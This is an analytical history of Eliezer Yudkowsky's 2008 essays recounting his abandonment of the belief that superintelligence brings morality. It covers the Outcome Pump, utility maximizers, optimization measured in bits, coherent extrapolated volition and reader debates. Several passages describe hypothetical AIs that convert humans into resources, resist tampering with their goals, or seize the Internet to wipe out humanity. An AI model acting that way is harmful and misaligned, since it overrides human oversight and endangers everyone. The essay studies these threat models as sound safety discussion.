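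Yudkowsky thought at the time that he was writing about AI, but in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that his real subject was human intelligence and how evolution had produced it. His argument with Goertzel that May supports this. Goertzel was building an AI called Novamente, which represented thoughts as networks of symbols. In a message of May 4, Yudkowsky objected that thought doesn't work that way. When a person imagines a cat, he wrote, a cat-shaped pattern of activity appears in the visual cortex, and Novamente had nothing comparable. Goertzel also wanted the program to invent concepts by opening up old ones and recombining their contents. Yudkowsky did not believe that people do this, but he allowed that it might be worth trying in an AI, "as long as all the complex machinery is still there". He accepted that an AI could differ from the human brain, but he still used the brain to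 decide what an AI needed.

By his recollection, a reader named Emil Gilliam noticed this too. Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan for an AI looked much like his account of the human mind, and asked if he was staying too close to it. Yudkowsky did not want to copy the brain, which he considered a hack produced by natural selection, but the only levels of organization he had proposed for the AI were those he had described in human thinking. He replied that engineers probably couldn't build the alternative, which he called a "Completely Alien Mind Design", because they wouldn't understand it while building it. By 2008 he regarded this as an excuse. He argued that someone who understands a thing can usually rebuild it in a different form, whereas someone who doesn't understand flight will think a flying machine needs feathers.

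### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky admits with some embarrassment that what changed his mind was a science-fiction story he was writing, which was still unfinished in 2008. In the plot, a physical effect working across time limited what could happen. If C had to happen, then B had to happen first to bring it about, and A before that. He won't reveal more, but refers readers to a similar device, the Outcome Pump, which he described in November 2007 in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

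The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user sets it for heads and flips a coin, the user sees heads, because the machine resets every history in which the coin lands tails. It can also work by degrees. Suppose it resets 99 percent of the histories with heads and 1 percent of those with tails. The coin itself is fair, so the histories that survive are in the proportion

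heads : tails = 0.5 × 0.01 : 0.5 × 0.99 = 1 : 99

and the user will almost certainly see tails.

Yudkowsky then imagines a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so he gives it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. The Pump also has a button for users who regret the result, and it resets nearly every history in which someone presses that button. A burning beam falls on the man before he can reach it. The Pump is very unlikely to reset this history, because his mother is far from the building and nobody has pressed the button.

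The Pump has no thoughts, so it neither bears the man malice nor misunderstands him. It filters histories by a number that left out almost everything he cared about, including his mother's life. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the story to show how much information it takes to specify what people value, and therefore how much a superintelligence would have to be made to *want*. He stressed that the story is not about what an AI could understand or predict.

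### From three cases to one concept

Before he thought of the device, Yudkowsky knew of two processes that produce intricate, well-fitted results. Natural selection has no foresight and works through variations in living animals, while human engineers can imagine a design, see that it would fail and discard it without building it. With only these two examples, he had treated them as opposites, which he later compared to dividing all fruit into apples and strawberries. The device in the story fit neither category because it didn't breed or imagine anything, but it also produced results that would almost never happen by chance. He looked for what all three had in common and arrived at the idea of an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

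Many AI researchers had already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky thinks this looks like the same idea as optimization only in hindsight, because the word "goal" makes people picture somebody who wants something. They then ask whether that somebody is wise enough to choose between goals, or will realize that its goals aren't what the programmers meant. He had spent years on questions like these. They don't come up with the Outcome Pump, because nobody would expect it to realize that blowing up the building was wrong.

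Yudkowsky pictured an optimizing mind as a loop that takes in information from the senses and sends instructions to muscles or motors. Between the two, a model gives the probability that each possible action will lead to each possible outcome, and a utility function assigns each outcome a numerical value. The mind uses both to search for the action with the highest expected utility.

In an invented example, a machine runs a steelworks and is choosing between three plans. The table gives each plan's expected utility under two utility functions, one that counts bridges and one that counts paperclips.

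| Plan | What the model predicts | Counting bridges | Counting paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll girders | 90% chance of 10 bridges, otherwise nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Draw wire | 80% chance of 1,000,000 paperclips, otherwise nothing | 0 | 800,000 |
| Split the plant | 50% chance of 4 bridges and 400,000 paperclips, otherwise nothing | 2 | 200,000 |

The machine rolls girders when given the first function and draws wire when given the second. Its model and search method are the same in both cases, and so is its intelligence.

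The model could also contain a great deal of moral knowledge. It might predict that drawing wire will leave a flooded town without a bridge, that people will drown, and that nearly everyone will call the decision monstrous. A better model would predict these facts more accurately, but the score in the last column would still be 800,000, because the function counts only paperclips.

Bostrom had shown Yudkowsky much the same machine, called RatioBot, in March 1999, and Yudkowsky had answered that the human mind doesn't work like that. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky wrote that when he first took up AI morality, at twenty, he saw at once that a machine maximizing a constant utility function won't let anyone tamper with it. If so, he knew the mathematics by about 2000, yet he says that in 2001 he still did not know whether a real superintelligence could turn everything within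 its reach into paperclips, and recommended Friendly AI just to be sure. He seems to have thought of Bostrom's robot as a strange kind of mind. It would have looked less strange once he had stopped using the human mind as his model and started from a definition that also covered evolution and an imaginary time machine.

### Measuring optimization in bits

In the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky published a way of measuring how strongly a process optimizes, first in *Optimization* and then at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a list of the possible outcomes and the order in which the process ranks them. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, and compares this with the total:

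optimization power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes, a process that achieves its first choice has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. If it achieves only its fourth choice, four outcomes are at least as good, so the target is one in 256 and the score is 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the target, so 20 bits is about one in a million.

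If people rank the same 1,024 outcomes in the opposite order, the process that got its first choice still scores 10 bits by its own ranking. It scores zero by the human ranking, because it produced the outcome people rank last. The formula works for any ranking, and Yudkowsky pointed out that powerful optimizers need not share the same one. His 1996 definition of smartness also didn't mention what a mind wants, but he hadn't yet noticed what followed from leaving that out.

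Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many kinds of problem, so a full measure would have to include the resources used as well as raw optimization power. By this standard, evolution is stupid, because although it has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, it needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time.

The measure has technical weaknesses, some of which readers raised immediately. The score depends on which outcomes are listed. If someone adds another 1,024 outcomes, all worse than the originals, the process that got its first choice now scores 11 bits for the same achievement. One reader complained that the figure mostly reflected the size of the problem, and another comment noted that a method that simply tries everything will look best if the resources it uses aren't counted. A later LessWrong post, *How to measure optimisation power*,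 questioned what a million random tries would mean. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares Yudkowsky's formula with several alternatives and explicitly defines the baseline as the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Yudkowsky himself said that nobody could calculate the number exactly for most real problems. Fixing these faults wouldn't support the early belief, because the alternatives also take the agent's preferences as a separate input and don't restrict what those preferences can be.

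### What the 1997 design would have done

The new picture separated the early belief's claim about knowledge from its claim about motivation. A machine adds what it learns to its model but chooses its actions according to its utility function, and improving the model doesn't change the function. Yudkowsky had defined "right" as whatever compels any mind, but such a machine can follow a moral argument to its conclusion, store the conclusion as a fact about ethics or human beings, and go on making paperclips. In 2004 he called the early belief "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder". He wrote that at sixteen he had thought he only needed to build a powerful self-improving optimization process and "wave it cheerily on its way".

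He then considered what his own earlier plan would have done. The essay calls it the AI goal system of Eliezer1997, evidently the Interim Goal System he published in 1998, with its unknown final goal and provisional guesses. He concluded that, roughly speaking, the system would have turned everything it could ever reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

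Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he reached this result, and one reader complained that the essay had not connected it to the insight about optimization. He probably reasoned roughly as follows. A machine that doesn't know its final goal can still work out that some things, such as energy and computing power, are useful for nearly every goal. Suppose it has a ton of matter and 100 possible goals, all equally likely. Using the matter for one goal gains 10 points if that goal is right and nothing otherwise, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Turning the matter into fuel and computers gains 5 points whichever goal is right. The machine therefore keeps making fuel and computers until one goal becomes more than 50 percent likely. If no goal justifies itself to every mind, the machine may never find evidence that makes any goal that likely. By the same calculation, it would turn human bodies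 into fuel and computers too, because keeping people alive is only one of the hundred possible goals.

A commenter imagined explorers finding a derelict region of the galaxy where such an AI had used up everything else and finally turned itself into the last handful of tools.

Yudkowsky writes that the design would "definitely, no two ways about it" have wiped out humanity, but in the next sentence he says he can describe what it would have done only so far as it was coherent enough to discuss. The second remark is more careful. By 1999 he was planning to give the AI guesses about what is good, such as that joy probably is. If a guess like that were more than 50 percent likely in the example above, the machine would stop storing matter and start turning it into whatever feels the most joy. People probably wouldn't survive this either, so he had better grounds for expecting their extinction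 than for saying what would replace them. The generic tools still mattered to him, because in 1998 he had been prepared to accept the end of humanity if it led to something greater, and a universe of unused equipment is of no value to anybody.

### Minds that are not optimizers

The early belief was about *any* superintelligence, so one possible exception refutes it. A defender could say that a machine devoted to paperclips would not really be intelligent, whatever it managed to do. But redefining the word doesn't make anyone safer. Yudkowsky answered in *Optimization* that "you are still dead" if a merely "mechanical" AI breaks into the Internet, builds nanotechnology and wipes out humanity.

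The argument does not show that every mind works this way. A different sort of mind might treat a good moral argument as a reason to change what it pursues, much as Yudkowsky had once said people change their purposes. His own later writing implies that such minds are possible. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, also from 2008, he wrote that for almost any logically consistent property, some possible mind has it. If there are moral truths to discover, some possible superintelligence would discover them and act on them. But its builders would have to choose that design out of all the others, and the early belief had been attractive because it implied they didn't need to choose.

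In response to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a commenter called Roko objected that "not all configurations of matter worthy of the name 'mind' are optimization processes", and gave his own mind as an example. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that Roko's mind surely tried to steer the future into states he preferred. Roko agreed, but said that steering the future some of the time is different from having a utility function and always maximizing it. To illustrate the difference, he wrote a three-line program for a world with two states. It produces state A, then state B, then starts over.

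No utility function over the two states can explain this program, because the program should then stay in whichever state has the higher number. Legg suggested a function that gives 1 to a history in which the states alternate and 0 to every other history. Roko replied that if utility functions can apply to whole histories, then every agent trivially maximizes one, since some function always gives the highest number to whatever the agent does. Another commenter, Carl, pointed out that the standard theories do use histories. A person who values pleasure, for example, values something that takes time.

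Both of them had a point. It's reasonable to care about histories, but a theory that can describe any behavior as maximizing something doesn't predict any behavior. Yudkowsky's test supports Roko's side. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he says that if a coin always comes up heads, nobody needs to add that it *wants* to. He thought something was worth calling an optimizer only when its aims are easier to predict than its steps. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, will predictably win by moves its opponent can't foresee. Roko's program is easier to predict from its three lines of code than from any aim.

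Another commenter mentioned circular preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a utility function would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. Lara Foster had suggested in the comments on *Optimization* that schoolgirls rank boyfriends this way, and someone had asked for "a really solid example". Yudkowsky had already written in his post that a system going through such a cycle isn't optimizing.

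In the reply to Roko that is evidently his, Yudkowsky conceded most of the objection. He wrote that not all minds are good optimizers, that "humans in particular are hacks", and that he did not regard people as maximizers of expected utility, but he added, "Still, the insight is the insight." He had similarly written in 2004 that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions". The concession does not weaken his case against the early belief, which is false if even one dangerous kind of mind is possible. But Roko had also said that he had seen no evidence that other kinds of minds turn into utility maximizers when they modify themselves, and Yudkowsky did not address this there. Anyone who wants to predict what advanced AIs will *usually* be like needs an answer to that point. The optimization concept alone supports only the weaker claim that great intelligence can serve almost any aim,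 which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis.

### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he looked back at his old design in late 2002. He had once persuaded a man who wanted to evolve an AI that this was dangerous, and the man had cried out that he himself had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought it would be vain to say the same about himself when his ego deserved "a major punch to the stomach". But he also refused to take comfort in having no code ready to run, because he had intended to build the AI and run it.

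For six years he had adjusted his arguments but kept his plan. Now he decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet". He found this hard because, in his experience, people in the field respected researchers who had code, or who at least said they would start coding as soon as they had the money. They had no category for someone who intended to build an AI but was still working out how. He thinks fear of losing status held him back in 2001, but that sharing the field's attitude held him back more.

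He also attributes the delay to never having felt that the future could die, although he understood that he himself could and had always worn a seat belt. In the 1990s he recognized that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he still assumed that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, with its precautions against fundamental mistakes by the programmers, he did not emotionally believe in failure. In late 2002 he realized that "Nature was allowed to kill me".

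He meant that good intentions don't protect anyone, and neither does being better than one's rivals. The most careful project in existence could still kill everyone if it wasn't careful enough for the problem, because nobody is "being graded on a curve". A clever argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. He had argued for going ahead without complete knowledge, and now thought this had seemed acceptable only because of his ignorance, since a person who doesn't know the rules can't tell what will happen if they break them.

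When other would-be builders asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure that their plans wouldn't work, he compared this to asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. By the measure of optimization, a builder who picks blindly needs 10 bits of luck if only one in 1,024 possible designs has a good result, and about 20 bits if only one in a million does. Yudkowsky believed that the fraction of good designs was very small. The lottery comparison is weaker for builders who know something about what they are doing, because they are not picking blindly, and the main question is then how much they know. He concluded that the only policy that could have saved him in his earlier state was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew that it was safe. Legg was among the readers who thought this too cautious, since other projects would go ahead anyway.

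Yudkowsky stopped trying to write the AI without giving up on building one. A reader quoted a message of his from December 9, 2002, and asked whether it came before or after his realization. In it he says he would like to see research organizations try to enhance human intelligence, and he offers his old ideas to anyone with at least $100 million a year and a way past the legal problems. He had ranked such enhancement above AI in 1996, but he stayed with AI because he thought humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support enhancement, while computers kept getting faster. Six years after the message, in what is evidently his reply to another reader, he wrote that his past failures had "prevented me from writing code as yet" and had led him to spend much of his time on the theory of Friendly AI.

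### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a superintelligence will steer towards whatever its utility function ranks highest, somebody has to decide what it should aim at. Yudkowsky gave his answer in May 2004 in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He kept the term "Friendly AI" but said "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The essay deals only with what to aim at. He said the harder problem was to build a machine that keeps any chosen aim without wiping out humanity.

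Yudkowsky starts with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and extends it to more complicated cases. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, but hatred is his real motive, and he would be horrified to realize this. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

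He proposed that the AI work this out for all of humanity. He described the result as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and if we were more like the people we wish we were and had grown up together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a slight and confused one held by 60 percent, and preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky intended this as a starting point. The AI would use it to find out what program humanity would want to run, and might then replace itself with something quite different.

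He still left the moral answers to a mind more capable than his own, and he still thought that programmers had no special right to decide them. But the AI was now to look for the answers in human minds, and would do so only if its builders succeeded in making it care about them. He left room for his old hope, since if some moral argument were so clear that every human being who listened to it had to agree, the AI would find it when it extrapolated what people would think. He doubted that any such argument exists, and it would have to persuade only human beings, whereas in the 1990s he had expected one that would persuade every possible mind.

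The essay does not explain how to write such a program, and Yudkowsky admitted that the task might be impossible or badly defined. Two days after he first wrote it, he decided that the rules about how much agreement to require did not belong in the starting program after all. He left them in the published text to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

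## 2008: the lessons he drew, his readers' objections, and the record of the time

When Yudkowsky told this story in 2008, he had gone nearly six years without starting to write an AI. He had saved the story until after his posts on metaethics, so that readers would already know what was wrong with the 1997 argument. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he describes his mistake as giving "a mysterious answer to a mysterious question". He had explained why a superintelligence would behave well by appealing to a rightness he could not explain. LessWrong's readers later reread the old posts one at a time, and the summary in *Seq Rerun The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reduces the essay to this point, that he "took a mysterious view of morality".

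He drew broader lessons from the mistake, and most of them would apply to someone who had never thought about AI.

### What he wanted readers to learn

The lesson he had drawn from his work on Friendly AI, that actions matter more than the reasons for them, also appears in *My Best and Worst Mistake*, where he writes that what a person ends up doing "screens off the clever reason" for doing it. The phrase comes from probability theory. An action screens off a reason if, for someone who already knows the action, learning the reason doesn't change the probability of any result:

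P(result | action, reason) = P(result | action)

Yudkowsky's example is his old conviction that intelligence could have no simple mathematical theory. He came to think this was false, but it had led him to read widely, and he learned as much from the books as someone who read them for a good reason. If a clever argument had persuaded him not to read them, he would have been left with nothing once he found the argument was wrong. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he advises people to strip their actions of all justification and see if they still look good as "mere brute facts".

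He admits that his history is a biased sample. He counts a surprising number of "semi-accidental successes" in it, and says that if he had run into a true dead end, people probably wouldn't be reading him. Others may have had equally bad reasons in 1996 and disappeared from view.

He also wanted people to admit a large error all at once, instead of in small steps as he had done. He called this "Halt, melt, and catch fire", which means stopping work and no longer trusting any belief that depended on the faulty one. He recognized that people stick to plans partly because constantly changing direction wastes effort. That makes the advice harder to follow than it sounds, since a person has to know which of his assumptions the others depend on before he can tell when to halt.

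His lesson about not acting on undefined concepts applies most directly to the 1997 argument. He writes that "informal" is sometimes another way of saying "held to low standards". If he had tried to define "right" in 1997, he would have had to choose between "what people mean when they call an act right" and "what would move every possible mind", and he might have noticed that these were different.

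His last lesson was that a good argument for taking a risk gives no protection if the risk turns out badly. He devoted an essay to why he had found this so hard to believe.

### Where the series ends

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky traces his mistake to a feeling that everything would be all right in the end. He had never put the feeling into words, so no argument had changed it, and he invented a thought experiment to get rid of it.

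Yudkowsky begins with the God he believed in as a small child, who will step in before anything truly unbearable happens but doesn't fetch people lemonade from the refrigerator. He then describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule based on how many of their neighbors are alive. The rule is simple, yet the grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain thinking creatures. If somebody ran a grid in which such creatures suffered endless torture, the child's God would reach into the computer and stop it.

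But somebody could ask only what the rule *would* produce from a given starting pattern, and that question has a mathematical answer that even God can't change. Since the rule includes nothing about innocence or pain, some starting patterns will produce a Genghis Khan who murders a million people and dies happy. Yudkowsky argues that the laws of the real universe include nothing about innocence or pain either.

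Yudkowsky thought that many atheists still reason as if someone were watching over the world. They may trust democracy, technology or trade never to lead to a lasting disaster, and then find arguments for that trust. He suggested that people who can't picture a law-governed universe in which such a disaster happens aren't ready to estimate its probability. He thought that even rationality doesn't guarantee safety, since a twelfth-century peasant who understood his situation perfectly would still have died.

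The thought experiment shows only that catastrophe is possible, and Yudkowsky needed to show more than that, since laws that allow extinction also allow a lucky escape. Phil Goetz, a regular commenter, compared Yudkowsky's position to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. In Goetz's version, losing the universe would be so bad that it justifies any amount of caution, whatever the odds. Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal's wager fails because it gives no good reason to think Christianity is more likely than a religion that saves only non-Christians, and that the case for Friendly AI doesn't have this fault. Carl Shulman added that the odds do matter. He argued that if the chance of AI causing extinction were small enough, people should worry about asteroids instead, because they can at least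 work out what a given sum of money would achieve against them.

The final essay, *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, tells how Yudkowsky came to regard probability theory as a law that all good reasoning has to obey. It opens with a puzzle. A mathematician remarks that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys? A quarter of two-child families have two boys, half have one of each and a quarter have two girls. If someone had *asked* her whether at least one was a boy, every family in the first two groups would answer yes, and the probability would be 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. But she volunteered the remark, and a mother with one of each might just as easily have mentioned the girl. Only half of the mixed families would then produce the remark:

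P(two boys | remark) = 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

Someone told Yudkowsky that orthodox statisticians say 1/3 because they refuse to guess what the mother would have said. He answered that they were guessing anyway, because 1/3 is correct only if a mother with one boy and one girl is certain to mention the boy. One reader objected that in some cultures she might well mention a son first. That would move the answer back towards 1/3, which supports Yudkowsky's point that people can't avoid the assumption by not stating it.

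He found the same attitude throughout *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by E. T. Jaynes, who would work a problem in several ways to show that every legitimate method gave the same answer. Yudkowsky had chosen his plans for Friendly AI because they seemed like good ideas. Other would-be builders had plans that seemed good to them, often made up on the spot when he questioned them, and no two agreed. He decided to accept a design only if he understood it well enough to see that nothing else would work. None of his old theories came close to meeting that standard, so he discarded them and began trying to extend probability and decision theory to minds that can examine and rewrite themselves.

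Readers objected to this standard in the comments on the essay. Larry D'Anna thought the opening chapters of Jaynes's book were full of technical mistakes and did not prove that the rules of probability are as binding as Yudkowsky said. Goetz asked for ten or twenty scientists who had succeeded by doing only what they could not do in any other way, and guessed that such discoveries were at most a twentieth as common as the rest. Another reader answered that most scientists can wait for a lucky accident because their accidents rarely kill everyone. This is a good reason to want the higher standard, but it doesn't address Goetz's doubt that anyone could work that way on a new problem.

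Yudkowsky recalls in the essay that Emil Gilliam, annoyed that Yudkowsky read only what was online, bought him a book on the psychology of judgment. Gilliam confirmed this in the comments. He dated his annoyance to 2002 and 2003, remembered the online-only rule as a joke, and said that he had never read the book himself.

At the end of the series, Yudkowsky looks forward to finding out that he is still wrong. He hopes his future self will be unable to read these essays "because of all the wincing", since that would mean he had improved.

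### Shane Legg and the race to build AI

The main strategic dispute took place in the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg summed up Yudkowsky's strategy as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. He objected that people who study safety without a concrete design would probably miss something important. He also argued that solving safety would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that solved safety before building would be unlikely to finish first.

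Yudkowsky did not accept that these were separate jobs. He described work on Friendly AI as work on AGI "in which large sections of the solution space have been crossed out as unstable", so good behavior could not be a module added later. He said he had already found a handful of basic problems that looked like "automatic killers", and that other AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He told Legg to ignore rivals and deadlines, because being short of time would not make the problem easier.

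Legg replied that this didn't affect his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was small, was trying to solve a harder version of the problem than everyone else, and allowed itself fewer methods, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was nuts. He would rather have a machine that would *probably* kill everyone than one whose builders had never considered the question, and he wanted people to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

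Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that a partial effort is worth almost nothing. He compared safety to a secret key of 150 bits. Someone who knows 100 of them has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of guessing the other 50. Finding ten more bits improves the chance a thousandfold, to about one in 10¹², but the guess will still almost certainly fail. Nesov thought that people should use a plan they knew had a 1 percent chance of success if the alternative was almost certain doom. But he thought it would be very strange to know that much about a plan without understanding it nearly completely.

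An invented example shows where Legg and Nesov disagree. Let q be a team's chance of building the first AGI, s the chance that its design is safe, and r the chance that a rival's design is safe. The chance that the first AGI is safe is then

q × s + (1 − q) × r

Suppose that r is 1 percent.

| Strategy | Chance of being first | Chance that the team's design is safe | Chance that the first AGI is safe |
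|---|---|---|---|
| Solve safety first | 1% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Hurry, and partial safety work helps | 20% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Hurry, and partial safety work is useless | 20% | 1% | 1.0% |

Legg's advice is better than Yudkowsky's if partial work helps and worse if it doesn't, and neither side had evidence about which was true. Nesov thought the target was tiny because human morality is complicated and won't turn up in a machine by chance. Tim Tyler objected in a later comment that most ways of putting together the parts of a 747 don't fly either, which is of little concern to people planning a flight. His objection is fair up to a point, but aircraft designers could learn from crashes because people were still alive to study them, and a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to do that.

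Another commenter, homunq, thought AI researchers could learn in the same way. He expected that they would build a series of machines, each somewhat cleverer than the last, and would "stub our toe many times" before they could do anything fatal. Tarleton asked how confident he was that an AI would not suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability. Legg is right that concrete designs will teach people about safety if progress is gradual, but if it is sudden, people may learn their first serious lesson too late to use it.

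A team could also affect the outcome without winning. Nesov pointed out that if safety researchers persuaded the leading project to stop and let them work on its design, that project would become a Friendly AI project. Ben Goertzel, whose own AI project took a more practical approach, similarly said that if a breakthrough came from people writing code, it would be very good to have others who had thought hard about the theory. This possibility, which the example above leaves out, weakens Legg's claim that a team that comes second won't matter.

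Goertzel also disputed Yudkowsky's complaint that the field had no place for somebody who wants to build an AGI but doesn't yet know how. He said this was ordinarily called "theoretical AI research" and that plenty of academics did it. Yudkowsky replied that those academics no longer expected to build an AGI. If both were right, Yudkowsky's way of working was less unusual than he had suggested, but his reason for it was still rare.

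Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether he was waiting for a certainty that no human could have before switching on an AI. He said he was not asking for a probability of 1. He wanted an exact statement of what Friendliness means, a proof that the AI starts out with that property as long as its chips work properly, and a theory of what it will try to prove before it changes itself. He could imagine surviving an attempt only if it met this standard.

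By that measure he was far from ready. When readers complained that he had not defined "Friendly", he referred them to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which gives a direction for research but defines nothing exactly. He was not building an AI, so this did not break his rule about undefined concepts as it applied to building, but it fits poorly with his confidence that nearly everyone else's design would be fatal.

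### How far his errors lowered his confidence

A reader named Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. He added that Yudkowsky still wrote like a man who had never admitted a failure.

Yudkowsky answered that "confidence is cheap" and that pretending to have none is cheap too. He said that his failures had drastically raised the standard an idea about AI had to meet before he would rely on it. They had also kept him from writing code, and had recently led him to prepare for the possibility of someone else having to take over from him. He said of his tone, "I think that's just the way I write."

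This is consistent with his view that actions matter more than what people say about them, and he did take those actions. But Cormac had asked about confidence, and a person can become much more careful about building an AI while remaining just as sure of his theory about it. Yudkowsky gave him no estimate of how likely his new views were to be wrong. Readers needed one because he was asking them to accept conclusions about other people's projects, as well as telling them how he ran his own.

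His reply to another commenter, Yvain, suggests that he was still very sure of his judgment. Yvain argued that a careful team should keep studying safety until the last moment it could still beat its competitors, and that Yudkowsky must think very little of his competitors if he planned to wait until he was satisfied. Yudkowsky supposed that in 2000 he had been about as clever and knowledgeable as anyone could be while still charging ahead with an unsafe AI. He expected anyone more capable to see the danger and stop, and anyone less capable to waste years on bad methods. He acknowledged that he was "generalizing from one data point", yet called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs".

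Like the early belief, the argument relies on intelligence to produce good behavior. Yudkowsky could reply that he was now talking about human beings, who mostly want humanity to survive and need only to understand the danger. But a later commenter, William Quixote, wrote that clever people have different values and that some will take risks with other people's lives, as oil executives seem to. An intelligent and moral person may also work for an institution that pushes him to serve its aims instead of his own. Bostrom had made much the same point in 1998, when he said that some very intelligent people are very wicked.

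### The essays compared with the messages

Yudkowsky admitted he was unsure of dates, but in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he wrote that he could remember why certain things happened. However, a person looking back can easily supply a cause that fits what he now believes, and Yudkowsky did not reread his old writing to check.

Some of his slips, such as those about his priorities in 1996 and about when he first noticed the danger of nanotechnology, don't change what he believed or why it was wrong. Neither does the uncertain date of the final collapse. The essay places it in late 2002, but in the comments he says he had less than four months to go when he finished *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He put a draft of that chapter online in April, so the collapse would have come by August unless he went on revising the chapter.

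In the essays, Yudkowsky writes that by 2001 he had still not admitted that his earlier self was mistaken in any important way. But on November 6, 2000, little more than three months after the institute was founded, he told a member of the Extropians list named Spike that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". He said he had "gotten over this" and could now describe the whole subject in terms of cause and effect. He was publicly admitting an error about the assumption behind his early belief.

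It does not show that he had given up the belief. A default is what someone assumes when designing a system, and he could stop assuming it while still expecting it to be true. The following April he still thought it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and he was still in a hurry. The essays are therefore right that his plans hardly changed. But they make him sound more stubborn than he was, and they date his new way of thinking about morality too late. He was already trying to treat morality as ordinary cause and effect two years before the insight about optimization.

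In messages from February and March 1999, he argued that his design would work even if morality were subjective, and told Fabulich that the design no longer assumed an objective morality. Yet in November 2000 he described objective morality as the assumption he had only recently dropped. Both accounts are probably accurate. When a critic pressed him, he could show that the design did not need the assumption, but afterwards he went back to making it. This supports a central point of the essays, that he repaired his arguments and kept his plan.

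His account of his old optimism is harder to accept. In *Beyond the Reach of God* he says he once believed that "the extinction of humanity was not allowed", but in September 1998 he had told the Extropians list that he was willing to accept the painful death of the entire human race. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* fits the record better, because there he says he thought the Singularity was invulnerable. Considering human extinction in 1998 had not stopped him, because he thought a superintelligence might have a good reason for it. He stopped when he realized that it might have no reason at all. His mistake about morality therefore seems to have done more harm than the hopeful feeling he later identified as the root cause.

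The most serious omission is Bostrom. Yudkowsky doesn't name him in at least eight of the twelve essays, including those on the origin of the early belief, the 1997 argument, the first doubt and the final collapse. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, the person who questions whether a superintelligence would be moral is an unnamed "someone". *That Tiny Note of Discord* mentions "some debate", but presents the doubt that eventually undid the theory as Yudkowsky's own "one tiny lonely thought".

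He may well have reached that thought on his own, since the messages don't show Bostrom or Fabulich changing his mind. But both had already told him, publicly and at length, that a machine could reason perfectly and still not share human values. Readers who know only the essays will learn to examine their own small doubts, but not that an opponent had found the flaw in December 1998 and that Yudkowsky could have corrected his mistake nearly four years earlier by agreeing with him.

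## 2008 to 2026: the argument over whether intelligence brings morality

Yudkowsky published his main argument against his early belief in June 2008, three months before he recounted holding it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he lists "Eliezer1996" among the people who hoped that an unconstrained AI would "arrive at virtue of its own accord". He thought better of them than of people who dream of a moral command that no advanced mind could disobey, but he thought both groups were wrong for the same reason.

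### The argument from possible minds

Yudkowsky first argues by counting. About two to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less. The claim that *all* of them accept some moral argument has that many chances to be false, because one exception is enough. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the number of cases doesn't matter if something rules out exceptions. There are infinitely many even numbers above two, for example, and none of them is prime, because they are all divisible by two. Anyone who believes in a compelling moral argument thinks that something about reasoning rules out exceptions there too.

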